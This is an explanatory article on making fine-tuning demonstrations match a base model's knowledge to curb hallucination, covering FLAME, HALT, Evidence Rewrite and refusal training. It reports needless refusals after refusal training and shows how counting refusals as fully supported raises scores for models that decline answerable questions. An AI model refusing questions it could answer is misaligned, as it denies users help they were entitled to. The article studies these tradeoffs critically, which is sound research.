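# Building fine-tuning demonstrations from a model's own knowledge to avoid hallucination

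## How a correct training answer can exceed what the model knows

A large language model learns most of its facts in pre-training, when it is trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers turn it into an assistant by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on demonstrations, each an instruction paired with an answer the model learns to reproduce. The answers in many datasets were written by people, though some datasets use answers from a stronger model.

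A demonstration's answer can be correct, detailed and well written and still contain facts that the base model never learned. Training on such answers can make the model hallucinate more, that is, state false factual claims as if they were true. Developers usually judge demonstrations by the quality of their answers, which can miss this problem. Several research groups have tried to reduce these hallucinations. Some let the base model write the answers, some cut unfamiliar facts from human answers or drop unfamiliar examples, and some keep every fact but hold the model close to an earlier copy of itself during training.

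### Two signals in one demonstration

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, give an example from LIMA, a set of about a thousand hand-picked demonstrations. One answer supports a claim about how glial cells migrate in the brain by citing a 2009 article that is probably too obscure for a model to have learned in pre-training. The demonstration teaches the model to answer fully, in detail and with citations, but it also trains the model to produce this particular citation. If the base model already knows the article, training on the answer gives it practice in recalling the article. Otherwise, the model can fit the answer only by memorising a new fact or by learning to add a plausible citation wherever one seems to belong.

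*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes two intertwined signals in a training answer, one about how to answer and one about which facts to state. The first includes when to answer at all and how confident to sound.

Before the experiments on this problem, Leo Gao (2021) pointed out in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that a human demonstrator may know more than the model that learns to imitate them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, later made the same argument with an example reported by the news site The Decoder. Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model has not learned the answer, "Solo". Training on that correct answer then teaches the model to make answers up. The people who write the answers cannot easily avoid this, because they do not know what the model has learned.

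Some demonstrations carry more of this risk than others. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) separates fact-seeking instructions, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from instructions that call for invention, such as "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon". The distinction isn't sharp. Becker and colleagues note that even writing a haiku requires knowing the form's three lines and their syllable counts.

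### The claims a dataset requires

Becker and colleagues describe the problem using sets. They split the answer R to a prompt P into claims, which are single statements that a reader could check one by one. C(R | P) is the set of claims in R that the prompt doesn't already supply, so the model has to produce them from memory. Combining these sets across the whole dataset D gives K(D), the knowledge the dataset requires. K(M) is the set of claims the base model M knows.

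In ordinary SFT part of K(D) lies outside K(M). The aim is to build a new dataset, with answers R\*, such that

C(R\* | P) ⊆ K(M) for every prompt P in it.

An example fails this condition if its answer contains even one claim the model doesn't know. The condition covers only the facts that training answers require, not mismatches of style or skill.

Let W be the set of everything true of the real world and G the set of claims the model may produce after fine-tuning. Hallucinations are the claims in G that fall outside W. Keeping the training answers inside K(M) should reduce hallucinations, because the model is no longer trained to assert things it has no basis for, but it cannot eliminate them, since K(M) itself contains errors.

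Nobody can write out K(M), so every method needs a test to stand in for it, and "known" always means known according to that test. Some tests measure the probability the model gives to the words of a claim, and others check whether the model can recall the claim when asked. The same claim can pass one test and fail another.

### Known claims and supported claims

Whether the base model knows a claim is separate from whether the claim is true, and all four combinations occur. The studies discussed here count a claim as true if outside evidence, such as a Wikipedia page, supports it. Becker and colleagues asked the base model Qwen3-4B five questions about each factual claim and sampled two answers to each question. Several of their cases show the difference between knowledge and truth.

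The claim that the Beatles performed "Dear Prudence" is both supported and known, because all ten answers agreed with it. The claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe is supported but unknown, because all ten answers gave 27%, which is roughly dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy.

In the reverse case, a user quoted some lyrics and asked which song they were from. The correct answer was "Dear Prudence", but all ten of the model's answers named "Beautiful Day" by U2. The model gives this false answer as consistently as it gives many true ones, so a test based only on consistency would class it as known.

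A biography of Maja Jager, a Danish archer, gives an example of claims that are neither known nor supported. After ordinary SFT, the same base model described her as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest and gone on to Eurovision. Nobody ran the ten-answer test on those statements, but the model seems to have made them up rather than repeated a mistake it had stored.

A filter for what the model knows discards the correct 85% in the dark matter case and keeps the error in the U2 case, while a filter for what evidence supports does the opposite.

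### The finding that prompted the methods

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this suspicion in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first sorted short factual questions by what the base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could answer. Because a base model does not follow instructions, they put four worked examples before each question, using ten different sets of examples. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. A question counted as unknown only if all 170 answers were wrong. One unknown question was "Where is Benedict located?" The model's guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but the recorded answer is Hubbard County.

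They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown examples, varying the proportions but keeping the total number of examples fixed. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Performance on a development set peaked after five to ten passes through the data. When training stopped there, the model had fitted few of the unknown examples, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had fitted them all, and accuracy on new questions had dropped in proportion to the share of unknown examples in the mixture.

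A linear fit to all the runs explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy. From a baseline of 36.9%, accuracy rises by 7.3 points if the model fits a training set of only known examples and falls by 8.3 points if it fits one of only unknown examples. Fitting unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of questions that were absent from the training data. When the model trained only on unknown examples, its accuracy on the questions the base model had answered most reliably was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end of training.

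That study tested one model on answers a few words long, and the harm appeared mainly when training ran far longer than most developers would use. But Wu and colleagues saw truthfulness fall after only three passes over long-form answers containing unfamiliar material. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the pattern in newer Qwen and Llama models, and found that accuracy on facts held out of training stayed level when the models were trained only on facts they already knew.

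One of the two main explanations is that the model learns to answer even when it lacks the knowledge, because every demonstration contains an answer, whether or not the model knew enough to give it. In a related finding, Kang and colleagues (2024) reported that when a fine-tuned model faces an unfamiliar question, it tends to imitate the answers that accompanied unfamiliar examples in training.

The other explanation is that writing new facts into the network damages stored ones, either because space runs short or because the new facts sit too close to similar old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises work by Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of its answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

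The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If habit is the cause, the training answers have to change, whereas damage might be preventable without changing them. Kaplan and colleagues ran experiments to separate the two and largely favored damage, in the form of interference between similar facts. But they measured the loss of answers the model used to get right. Inventing a life for an obscure archer is a different failure, and the tests of long answers described next mostly catch that kind.

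### Scoring long answers

A biography is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. To calculate a model's FActScore, they split each answer into claims, check each claim against a chosen source, and find the share that the source supports. They then average these shares over all answers.

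The calculation assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that the source does not contradict itself and that every claim counts equally. The last assumption means that padding can raise the result. Becker and colleagues observed that their checker would pass a vague statement such as "she has released several albums" even in a biography of a person who does not exist.

Checking by hand cost Min and colleagues about four dollars an answer, so they also built an automatic version, in which language models split each answer into claims and check them using retrieved passages. The best variants came within two points of the human score on average, but were less reliable on single claims. Later studies use similar automatic checkers with different models and evidence, so small differences between scores from different papers mean little.

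Two sets of prompts recur in these studies. The first consists of requests for a "bio" of a named person who has a Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues used 183 people for the human checks and another 500 for the automatic ones, and later studies use sets of both sizes. The second set comes from *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), often shortened to WildHalu. They collected 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from real conversations with chatbots, and asked models to write a paragraph on what they knew about each. Just over half of the names have no Wikipedia page, so the evidence comes from web search. Wu and colleagues and Becker and colleagues each use 500 of the names.

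The score depends on how refusals are counted. Min and colleagues leave them out of the average, while Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported, like a flawless answer. In an invented example, a model writes four biographies of 20 claims each. The two about well-known people have 18 and 16 supported claims, and the two about obscure people have 6 and 4, so the supported shares are 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%. The table shows how much the counting of refusals affects the score by comparing this model with others that write the same biographies but refuse some of the requests.

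| Behaviour | FActScore, refusals left out | FActScore, refusals fully supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all four | 55.0 | 55.0 | 44 | 36 |
| Refuses the two obscure people | 85.0 | 92.5 | 34 | 6 |
| Refuses the two well-known people | 25.0 | 62.5 | 10 | 30 |
| Refuses all four | undefined | 100.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row the score rises from 55.0 to 92.5, although no sentence has become more accurate. Many users would still prefer that model, since it omits 10 true claims but avoids 30 false ones. The third row is more troubling because the model refuses to answer about exactly the people it could describe well, yet under the fully-supported convention it still scores higher than the model that answers about everyone. Under that convention, a refusal never lowers the score, and it raises the score whenever the answer it replaces contained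 an error. The number of supported claims reveals this problem, so Becker and colleagues report it beside the score, along with the number of refusals.

Leaving refusals out does not solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues tested 15 models, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of supported claims, 93.4%, but answered only 73% of the prompts, the lowest share of any model. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 scored highest under a stricter measure, which gives credit only for answers without a single error and none for refusals.

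The studies use win rates to measure how useful an answer is to the person who asked, which these other numbers don't measure. A strong language model reads two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one. Lin and colleagues use AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge. Wu and colleagues have GPT-4o compare each answer with one from a model trained on LIMA. They show it each pair in both orders, since a judge can favour an answer for its position, and they count each tie as half a win, so a model that wins 40% of comparisons and ties 20% scores 50. They also tell the judge to ignore truthfulness, so a detailed answer with many errors can beat a short, accurate one.

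## Replacing human answers with the base model's own

One way to keep training answers within a base model's knowledge is to have the model write them. Lin and colleagues built their method, FLAME, on this idea. In its SFT stage, the base model supplies some of the training answers. Preference training follows, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. Lin and colleagues developed the SFT stage from a small experiment with biographies.

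### A pilot study on biographies

Lin and colleagues tested whether more accurate training answers produce a more accurate model. To train Llama-2 7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters, they chose 500 people of varied nationality, profession and fame. For testing, they used the 183 people from Min and colleagues' human checks.

Llama-2-Chat 70B, a larger model that Meta had already fine-tuned, wrote biographies of five of the 500 people. The base model, with these five in its prompt as examples, wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495 people, which made 4,950 demonstrations. It then wrote a second set using retrieval, in which a search system found ten Wikipedia passages for each person and added them to the prompt.

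Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the base model on each set. The training examples contained only the request and the finished biography, so the copy trained on the second set had to produce from memory the information that the base model had taken from the passages.

They also trained each copy on preferences using direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common method. For the copy trained on self-generated biographies, they paired the base model's biographies of the same person and preferred the one with the higher FActScore. For the other copy, they preferred a biography written with Wikipedia over one written without it.

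| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with examples | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with examples and Wikipedia passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on self-generated biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with Wikipedia | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own better biography over own worse one | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
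| DPO, biography written with Wikipedia over own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Giving the base model Wikipedia passages raised its score by 16.3 points. Yet the model trained on these better biographies scored 35.7, lower than the 37.9 scored by the model trained on the weaker, self-generated ones. Both produced about the same number of supported claims, but the model trained on the Wikipedia-based biographies added about two more unsupported claims per biography.

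A gap of 2.2 points on 183 people is small, and Lin and colleagues give no error bars. Scores vary a lot between biographies because some of the people are famous and others are obscure. If the standard deviation were 25 points, which is only a guess, the average score would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. Testing both models on the same people removes some of this noise, but chance could still explain the gap. The safer conclusion is that much more accurate training answers brought no improvement.

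The pilot also gives little evidence that training on self-generated answers alone improves a model. The model trained on them scored slightly below the base model that generated them.

The preference-trained models differ far more, by 18.1 points, which is too much to be chance. Training the model to prefer the biographies written with Wikipedia lowered its score from 35.7 to 23.5 and added 11 unsupported claims to the average biography. However, the two runs differed in more than how familiar the facts were. One run used pairs selected by the same kind of score that later graded the model, which gave it an advantage. In the other, the rejected answer was always the model's own writing, so the training pushed the model away from everything typical of that writing, including its length and caution.

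### Why a base model needs examples

The pilot put five biographies in the prompt because a base model often fails to answer a bare instruction. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model tends to repeat the question, add questions of its own, or give background without answering. This makes sense for a model that has learned only to continue text, since one question often follows another on an exam paper or a forum page. If the prompt contains several instructions with their answers, the most likely continuation of a new instruction is another answer of the same kind.

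GPT-4's ratings of answers from Llama-2 7B, on a scale from 1 to 5, give a measure of how much this helps. With a template that only marked where the instruction ended and the answer should begin, the model scored 3.05 for helpfulness. A fixed set of plain examples raised this to 3.32, and examples chosen for their similarity to the instruction raised it to 3.98. Factual accuracy rose too, from 3.14 to 3.56 and then 4.00. The similar examples came from a pool of about 800,000, so they could be closer matches than a small dataset would allow.

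The same study gives some evidence that a base model can supply the content of an assistant's answers. The researchers took answers from the chat version of Llama-2 7B and checked which token (a word or part of a word) the base model ranked first at each position. This token matched the chat model's 77.7% of the time. The largest differences were mostly in stylistic words, such as "However", and in phrases used to apologize or warn. Many of the matching tokens would be easy for any model to predict, so the figure does not measure shared knowledge directly.

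*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested whether putting a fixed set of carefully styled examples in every prompt could replace fine-tuning. Across several newer families of models, the fine-tuned models followed instructions better in most cases. Finding similar examples for every request, instead of using a fixed set, also slows the model down. FLAME uses examples only to build the training data, so the fine-tuned model works without them.

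### How FLAME builds its training set

For the main experiments, Lin and colleagues moved to Llama-2 70B and to instructions of every kind. They took 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, and paired each with its top-ranked human answer. They first trained an ordinary SFT model on these pairs and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. This model is the baseline for FLAME and also does the sorting in the first step.

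1. The ordinary SFT model reads each instruction and says whether answering it requires factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It put 1,013 instructions, just under a third, in the fact-seeking group and the other 2,187 outside it.
2. For each fact-seeking instruction, a retrieval model finds the five most similar instructions in the dataset, together with their human answers.
3. These five pairs go into the base model's prompt, followed by the new instruction. The base model writes ten answers, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ.
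4. The new training set pairs each fact-seeking instruction with its ten self-generated answers and every other instruction with its human answer. A fresh copy of the base model trains on this set.

For the instruction "Please give me a brief history of coffee", the retrieved examples include requests for an outline of the history of Turkey and a brief history of Duke University's basketball team. Their human answers show what a short history looks like but contain nothing about coffee, so the base model has to supply the information about coffee itself. One of its answers begins with the statement that coffee is believed to have originated in Ethiopia, and another is a numbered list that dates the origin to the ninth century.

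This arrangement partly separates the two signals in a demonstration. People still show the model how to answer, through the examples in the prompt and the 2,187 remaining human answers, but the base model supplies the facts for fact-seeking instructions.

The question used to sort requests makes only a rough distinction. For example, the classifier put a request to solve a cubic equation by Cardano's method in the fact-seeking group, so the base model's attempts replaced the human solution. Recalling the method takes factual knowledge, but most of the difficulty is in the algebra, and a human solution might have been better to learn from for that part.

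FLAME's SFT stage needs no new human writing and no stronger model to write or check the answers. It does take extra computing time, because the developer has to train an ordinary model first, sample 10,130 answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and then train again. Each round of fine-tuning took Lin and colleagues about an hour on 64 Nvidia A100 chips.

### Results on Llama-2 70B

Lin and colleagues compared four models on the 183 biographies. The first was the base model with five biographies in its prompt. The others were fine-tuned on human answers only, on self-generated answers only, and on FLAME's mixture. The win rates come from AlpacaEval and compare each model with ordinary SFT, whose own win rate is 50% by definition.

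| Llama-2 70B | Win rate (%) | FActScore | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with examples | – | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary SFT, human answers | 50.0 | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| SFT, self-generated answers only | 48.1 | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| FLAME's SFT, mixed answers | 51.2 | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

Ordinary SFT cost the model 8.4 points of FActScore. FLAME's SFT won back 4.8 of them, or 57% of the loss.

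The loss came from unsupported claims added as the biographies grew longer. Compared with the base model, the ordinary SFT model wrote much fuller biographies, with 5.8 more supported claims and 13.3 more unsupported ones, or more than two additional errors for each additional true fact. FLAME's model added 4.6 supported claims and 6.0 unsupported ones, a much better ratio, though it still added more errors than facts.

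FLAME's model produced 1.2 fewer supported claims per biography than the ordinary SFT model, and 7.3 fewer unsupported ones. Part of this is because its biographies were shorter, averaging 39.4 claims instead of 47.9. But removing 8.5 claims at random from the ordinary SFT model's biographies would have cut about 4.8 unsupported claims and 3.7 supported ones, so the actual reduction fell much more heavily on unsupported claims. Length might still explain some of that difference, because biographies tend to open with the best-known facts, and stopping sooner leaves out the more doubtful ones.

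Lin and colleagues acknowledge that none of their fine-tuned models beat the prompted base model on biographies. They suggest that this may be an "alignment tax", a loss of knowledge that earlier researchers saw when training models to follow instructions. The comparison is also uneven, because the base model's prompt included five biographies that showed how long and detailed to be, while the fine-tuned models were given only the request. The 8.4 points, of which the 57% is a share, may therefore include the loss of those examples as well as any harm from unknown facts.

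Training may also have been too short for memorised facts to explain the 8.4-point drop. Lin and colleagues trained for 500 steps of 32 examples each, which for ordinary SFT is a little over three passes through the 4,830 examples. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, unknown facts had done almost no harm by that point, though a larger model may memorise them faster. Still, the drop looks less like the effect of memorising facts than of learning from full, confident human answers to write more than the model knows.

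The human answers and the base model's answers differ in length, detail and tone as well as in their facts, so FLAME's gain over ordinary SFT could come from any of these differences. The pilot is a cleaner test, because the same base model wrote both sets of biographies and the main difference was whether it had access to Wikipedia. But the pilot's SFT gap was too small to settle whether the facts explain the gain.

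On other fact-seeking prompts, the gains were smaller or absent. On 241 AlpacaEval instructions that Lin and colleagues' classifier identified as fact-seeking, the score rose from 38.6 to 41.4. FLAME's model made more supported claims (18.3 against 16.7) and fewer unsupported ones (27.7 against 29.0). On FAVA, a set of 141 knowledge-heavy prompts from several sources, the score fell slightly, from 54.4 to 54.2. The answers contained 3.4 fewer unsupported claims, but also 1.9 fewer supported ones.

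Lin and colleagues also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. FLAME's SFT scored higher than ordinary SFT on two measures based on word overlap when the models wrote out their answers, but slightly lower when they chose among given options (44.8% against 45.7% on one standard measure). Lin and colleagues consider the multiple-choice differences insignificant and note that their method targets long answers.

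The original score penalises answers with fewer than ten claims. Lin and colleagues left out this penalty because, they argue, AlpacaEval already rewards detail. Omitting it could favour a model that gives short answers, and they do not count refusals. But FLAME's model averages 39 claims per biography, so it can't have refused or cut short very many of them.

Later attempts have reproduced little or none of the gain. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports retraining the same 70B models on data rebuilt from the published sources. On the 183 biographies, ordinary SFT scored 53.9 and FLAME's SFT 54.6, a gain of 0.7 points compared with 4.8 in the original. The new baseline is more than nine points above the old one. Differences in scoring may explain part of that, but ordinary SFT may also have harmed factuality less this time, leaving little for FLAME to correct. Becker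 and colleagues applied the method to a smaller, newer model and found no gain.

### What the classifier adds

FLAME keeps human answers for two thirds of the instructions because replacing all of them lowered the model's win rate. When Lin and colleagues replaced every human answer, the model won 48.1% of its comparisons with ordinary SFT, while the mixed version won 51.2%. They conclude that human answers teach a model to follow instructions better. This makes sense for requests such as a funny story or advice on a delicate subject, where a prompted base model may not write as well as a person.

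The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With 805 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A rate of 48.1% is 15 wins short of an even split, and 51.2% is about 10 wins above it, so neither model clearly differs from ordinary SFT. A safer conclusion is that FLAME's SFT improved accuracy on biographies with no visible loss of usefulness.

The mixed version scored 49.5 for accuracy on biographies, and the fully self-generated version scored 48.5. On the fact-seeking AlpacaEval prompts, they scored 41.4 and 42.0 respectively. Replacing a third of the answers therefore improved accuracy about as much as replacing all of them. We would expect this if the harm came from the human answers to fact-seeking instructions, and it suggests that a developer can keep the human answers to other instructions.

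Lin and colleagues also tested a version without any sorting. Every instruction had one human answer and ten self-generated ones, and each time it came up in training, the program chose between the two sources with equal probability.

| FLAME's SFT stage | Win rate (%) | FActScore | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the classifier | 47.6 | 48.4 | 20.5 | 21.4 |
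| With the classifier | 51.2 | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

Removing the classifier lowered the win rate by 3.6 points and the biography score by 1.1. Its contribution to accuracy looks modest at this stage of training, although Lin and colleagues call identifying fact-seeking instructions the key to making a general assistant more factual. Without the classifier, the model still scored 3.7 points higher on biographies than with ordinary SFT, about three quarters of FLAME's full gain, even though half of its training on fact-seeking instructions used human answers.

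The unsorted model, which saw human answers half the time, won 47.6% of its comparisons, slightly less than the model that saw none. This is also odd, because if human answers keep a model useful, the unsorted model should have done better. The difference is well within chance, which is a reason not to rely on any of these small gaps. Lin and colleagues give a single score for each model and no error bars. In the conference paper's checklist, they say that win rates do not suit significance tests and that they followed established practice for FActScore.

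### Errors the base model writes and facts it leaves out

FLAME's SFT stage treats everything the base model writes as something it knows. Becker and colleagues object that this assumption fails in two ways. The model can invent a claim, which lies outside K(M) just as an unfamiliar fact in a human answer would. It can also repeat a mistake it learned in pre-training, which counts as known but is still false.

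The base models that FLAME starts from often make such errors. In the test biographies, 47% of the claims from the prompted Llama-2 70B were unsupported, as were 60% of those from Llama-2 7B. The test set includes many obscure people, so answers to everyday questions probably contain fewer errors. Lin and colleagues do not say how accurate the training answers were. The SFT stage trains on all ten answers to each instruction without checking them against evidence or discarding the worst.

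If the base model has not learned when an obscure archer was born, the ten biographies it generates might give several different years. Training on all ten would not teach the model any one year very firmly, but every biography would demonstrate giving an exact year as if it were known.

If hallucinations come from damage to the model's existing knowledge, invented claims in the demonstrations should be fairly harmless, because the base model already assigned them enough probability to generate them and has little new to store. If hallucinations come from a habit of answering regardless of knowledge, training on self-generated answers reinforces that habit. The five examples in the prompt make this worse because they are nearly always full answers, and a base model that continues the pattern will rarely decline to answer. The pilot is consistent with this account. A model trained on its own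 biographies, most of whose claims were unsupported, made errors at about the same rate as before.

Checking the answers against evidence before training would catch many of the false claims, but it requires a search for each claim and makes the method less simple.

Becker and colleagues also object that FLAME can discard facts the base model had already learned, because a self-generated answer replaces the whole human answer. A sampled answer can contain much less than the model could recall if asked. For example, a human answer about the Commodore 64 might mention the computer's sound chip. The base model may have learned about the chip and still leave it out of all ten of its answers, so the training set loses a fact that would have been safe to keep. Sampling ten answers instead of one should reduce this loss, since each may mention something the others omit.

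The results give only indirect evidence of how large the loss is. FLAME's model produced fewer supported claims than a model trained with ordinary SFT on biographies and FAVA, but more on the fact-seeking AlpacaEval prompts. The missing claims may include true facts that the base model never knew, which the method is meant to remove. To separate these from facts the base model did know, a developer would have to test it on each claim in the human answer.

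## Checking the model's own answers before training on them

A prompted base model can write fluent answers that are mostly false. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) tested four base models, each prompted with four examples. In short biographies of people picked at random from Wikipedia, 31% of Llama-3 70B's statements were correct, compared with 13% for Llama-3 8B and about 6% for Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. On medical questions, the same models got 61% to 84% right. FLAME trains on such answers unchecked, but several groups check them first. Some delete the errors, some end the answer at the first error, and some replace the whole answer with a refusal.

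### Keeping only the supported claims

Evidence Rewrite, a method by Becker and colleagues, adds a fact-check to FLAME. As in FLAME, only fact-seeking instructions get new answers, and each goes through six steps.

1. The base model writes an answer.
2. The base model receives its own answer back, with a request for a version twice as long that keeps all the information and adds new facts.
3. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, splits the longer answer into claims.
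4. For each claim, a search finds the five most relevant Wikipedia pages, and a ranking model picks the five best passages from them.
5. GPT-4o mini reads the passages and labels the claim as supported or not supported. The unsupported claims drop out.
6. GPT-4o mini, now as the rewriter, turns the remaining claims into an answer without adding information. If too little remains for a helpful answer, it writes a refusal.

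The second step compensates for the claims cut in the fifth, because an answer that loses half its claims would otherwise train the model to write very little. It also gives the base model another chance to include knowledge it left out. When Becker and colleagues skipped the second step, the fine-tuned model produced 19% fewer supported claims on the WildHalu prompts and 33% fewer on biographies, and the share of its claims that were supported also fell slightly.

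The lengthening prompt may encourage padding. One of its two worked examples is a biography of the Indian film director Lokesh Kanagaraj. The longer version adds only remarks such as praise for his "innovative storytelling", with no new films or dates. Vague praise is hard to refute, so some of it probably survives the check.

The rewriter is given the instruction and the list of supported claims, but not the base model's answer, so the order and wording of that answer are lost. Any advice or opinions in it are also lost, because the prompt for splitting claims excludes them. The new training answers have GPT-4o mini's style as well as fewer errors. Evidence Rewrite gave a modest gain over ordinary SFT and FLAME, and some of that gain could come from the change of style.

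### Ending an answer where it goes wrong

HALT can delete a false sentence from a biography without affecting the rest, but it treats calculations differently because later steps depend on earlier ones. For biographies, one language model splits the answer into single statements, and Llama-3 405B checks each against the person's full Wikipedia article. HALT removes the false statements and keeps the rest as a list. For mathematics, medicine and programming, Llama-3 405B compares the answer with a reference solution and looks for the first error. HALT replaces everything from that point on with "Unsure from here".

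One question is what fraction of a rectangle's area a triangle with the same base and height covers. A cautious training answer includes the triangle's area and then ends with the marker. A bolder one also includes the rectangle's area before ending, and the boldest includes the final answer, one half.

A threshold, α, controls how cautious the training answers are. The base model writes five answers to each question, HALT ranks them from least to most correct, and α determines which of them HALT cleans up and trains on. By the paper's formula, α = 0.4 picks the second-worst answer, 0.6 the middle one and 0.8 the second-best. This doesn't match the paper's description of the experiments, in which the researchers discard the two worst answers and use the other three. Either way, HALT starts from a worse answer when the threshold is lower, so less of the answer survives the cleanup. For Daniel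 the Stylite, a fifth-century saint, the lowest setting leaves only the date of his death, while the highest also leaves his approximate year of birth, his sainthood and his feast day.

The researchers measure correctness, the share of a model's statements or steps that are right, and completeness, the number of right ones divided by the number a full answer needs. They used HALT to train one Llama-3 70B model on all four subjects at the most cautious setting. Its correctness was 87%, compared with 51% after ordinary SFT. Its completeness was 25%, roughly half the level after ordinary SFT. If these averages held for an answer that needed ten statements, the ordinary model would give about 4.7 right and 4.5 wrong, and the HALT model about 2.5 right and 0.4 wrong.

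Any method that shortens answers could produce part of this effect, so the researchers included a control that trims answers to the same average length without regard to errors. They also trained a model to either answer in full or refuse completely. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3 70B trained separately on each subject. F1 is the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness, so it is low if either is low.

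| Training answers | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers, unchanged | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Random trimming | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Full answer or full refusal | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

HALT has a clear advantage on biographies. On the other three subjects it does about as well as ordinary SFT, which means the model loses completeness roughly in proportion to the correctness it gains. But partial answers beat complete refusals on all four subjects, by a wide margin in programming.

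The biography result did not hold for the weakest base models. Gemma-2 9B scored 0.09 with HALT and 0.15 with unchanged answers, and Mistral 7B scored 0.13 and 0.14 respectively. About 94% of their sampled statements were false, so the cleaned training answers can't have contained much.

HALT can also keep the doubtful steps and label them as uncertain. In a test on Llama-3 70B that left out biographies, the unlabelled steps were about as reliable as standard HALT's answers. With the labelled steps included, completeness stayed close to the ordinary level. A user who can check the work, such as a programmer, might well prefer this version.

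### Turning wrong answers into refusals

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related check, called knowledge probing, that Meta used on short questions instead of long answers. Meta takes a passage from the pre-training data and has Llama 3 write a factual question about it. Llama 3 answers the question several times, then grades the answers for correctness against the passage and for how informative they are. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal for the training data. Meta presumably grades for informativeness so that answers that are vague or already admit ignorance don't lead to refusals.

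The stated principle is that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Starting from pre-training text suits this aim because the model has already been trained on the facts in it at least once. The report describes the technique but doesn't give a measurement of how much it helped.

Microsoft used a similar method for Phi-4, a smaller model. Before this training, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the model almost never admitted ignorance and would invent an answer even to a question about the 297th-ranked tennis player. The developers ran Phi-4 several times on each question in a trivia set. They then trained it to give a correct answer to the questions it usually got right and to refuse those it usually got wrong. They also had GPT-4o turn the questions into plausible but unanswerable ones, for example by replacing Amelia Earhart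 with an invented aviator, and trained Phi-4 to refuse those. GPT-4o wrote both the correct answers and the refusals, and the developers used Phi-4's own attempts only to choose between them.

Not all laboratories have carried the practice into later fine-tuning. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a model built on Phi-4. The SFT data for this model cover only science and mathematics, code, and safety, and the report lists plausible but inaccurate information among its remaining faults.

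Tests by other researchers give a better idea of the downside. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) applied knowledge probing to six models that had already learned to follow instructions. It trained the models to refuse questions they had previously answered wrongly, then tested them on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. In the table, a refusal is needless if the original model had answered the question correctly.

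| Model | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Wrong before (%) | Wrong after (%) | Needless refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 58.5 | 46.6 | 40.8 | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 77.0 | 64.3 | 22.0 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.5 | 33.5 | 40.5 | 5.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 | 52.9 | 32.2 | 7.9 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 63.5 | 54.3 | 21.4 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 79.9 | 70.2 | 14.8 | 9.5 | 8.8 |

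Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. Llama-3.1 8B had the worst tradeoff, losing 9.7 points of correct answers to avoid 5.3 points of wrong ones. Meta had probably already trained it with knowledge probing, which would leave less to gain from doing more. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for other methods that build refusal data in advance from a model's right and wrong answers. They either lost much of their accuracy or failed to reduce hallucinations when the questions came from other fields.

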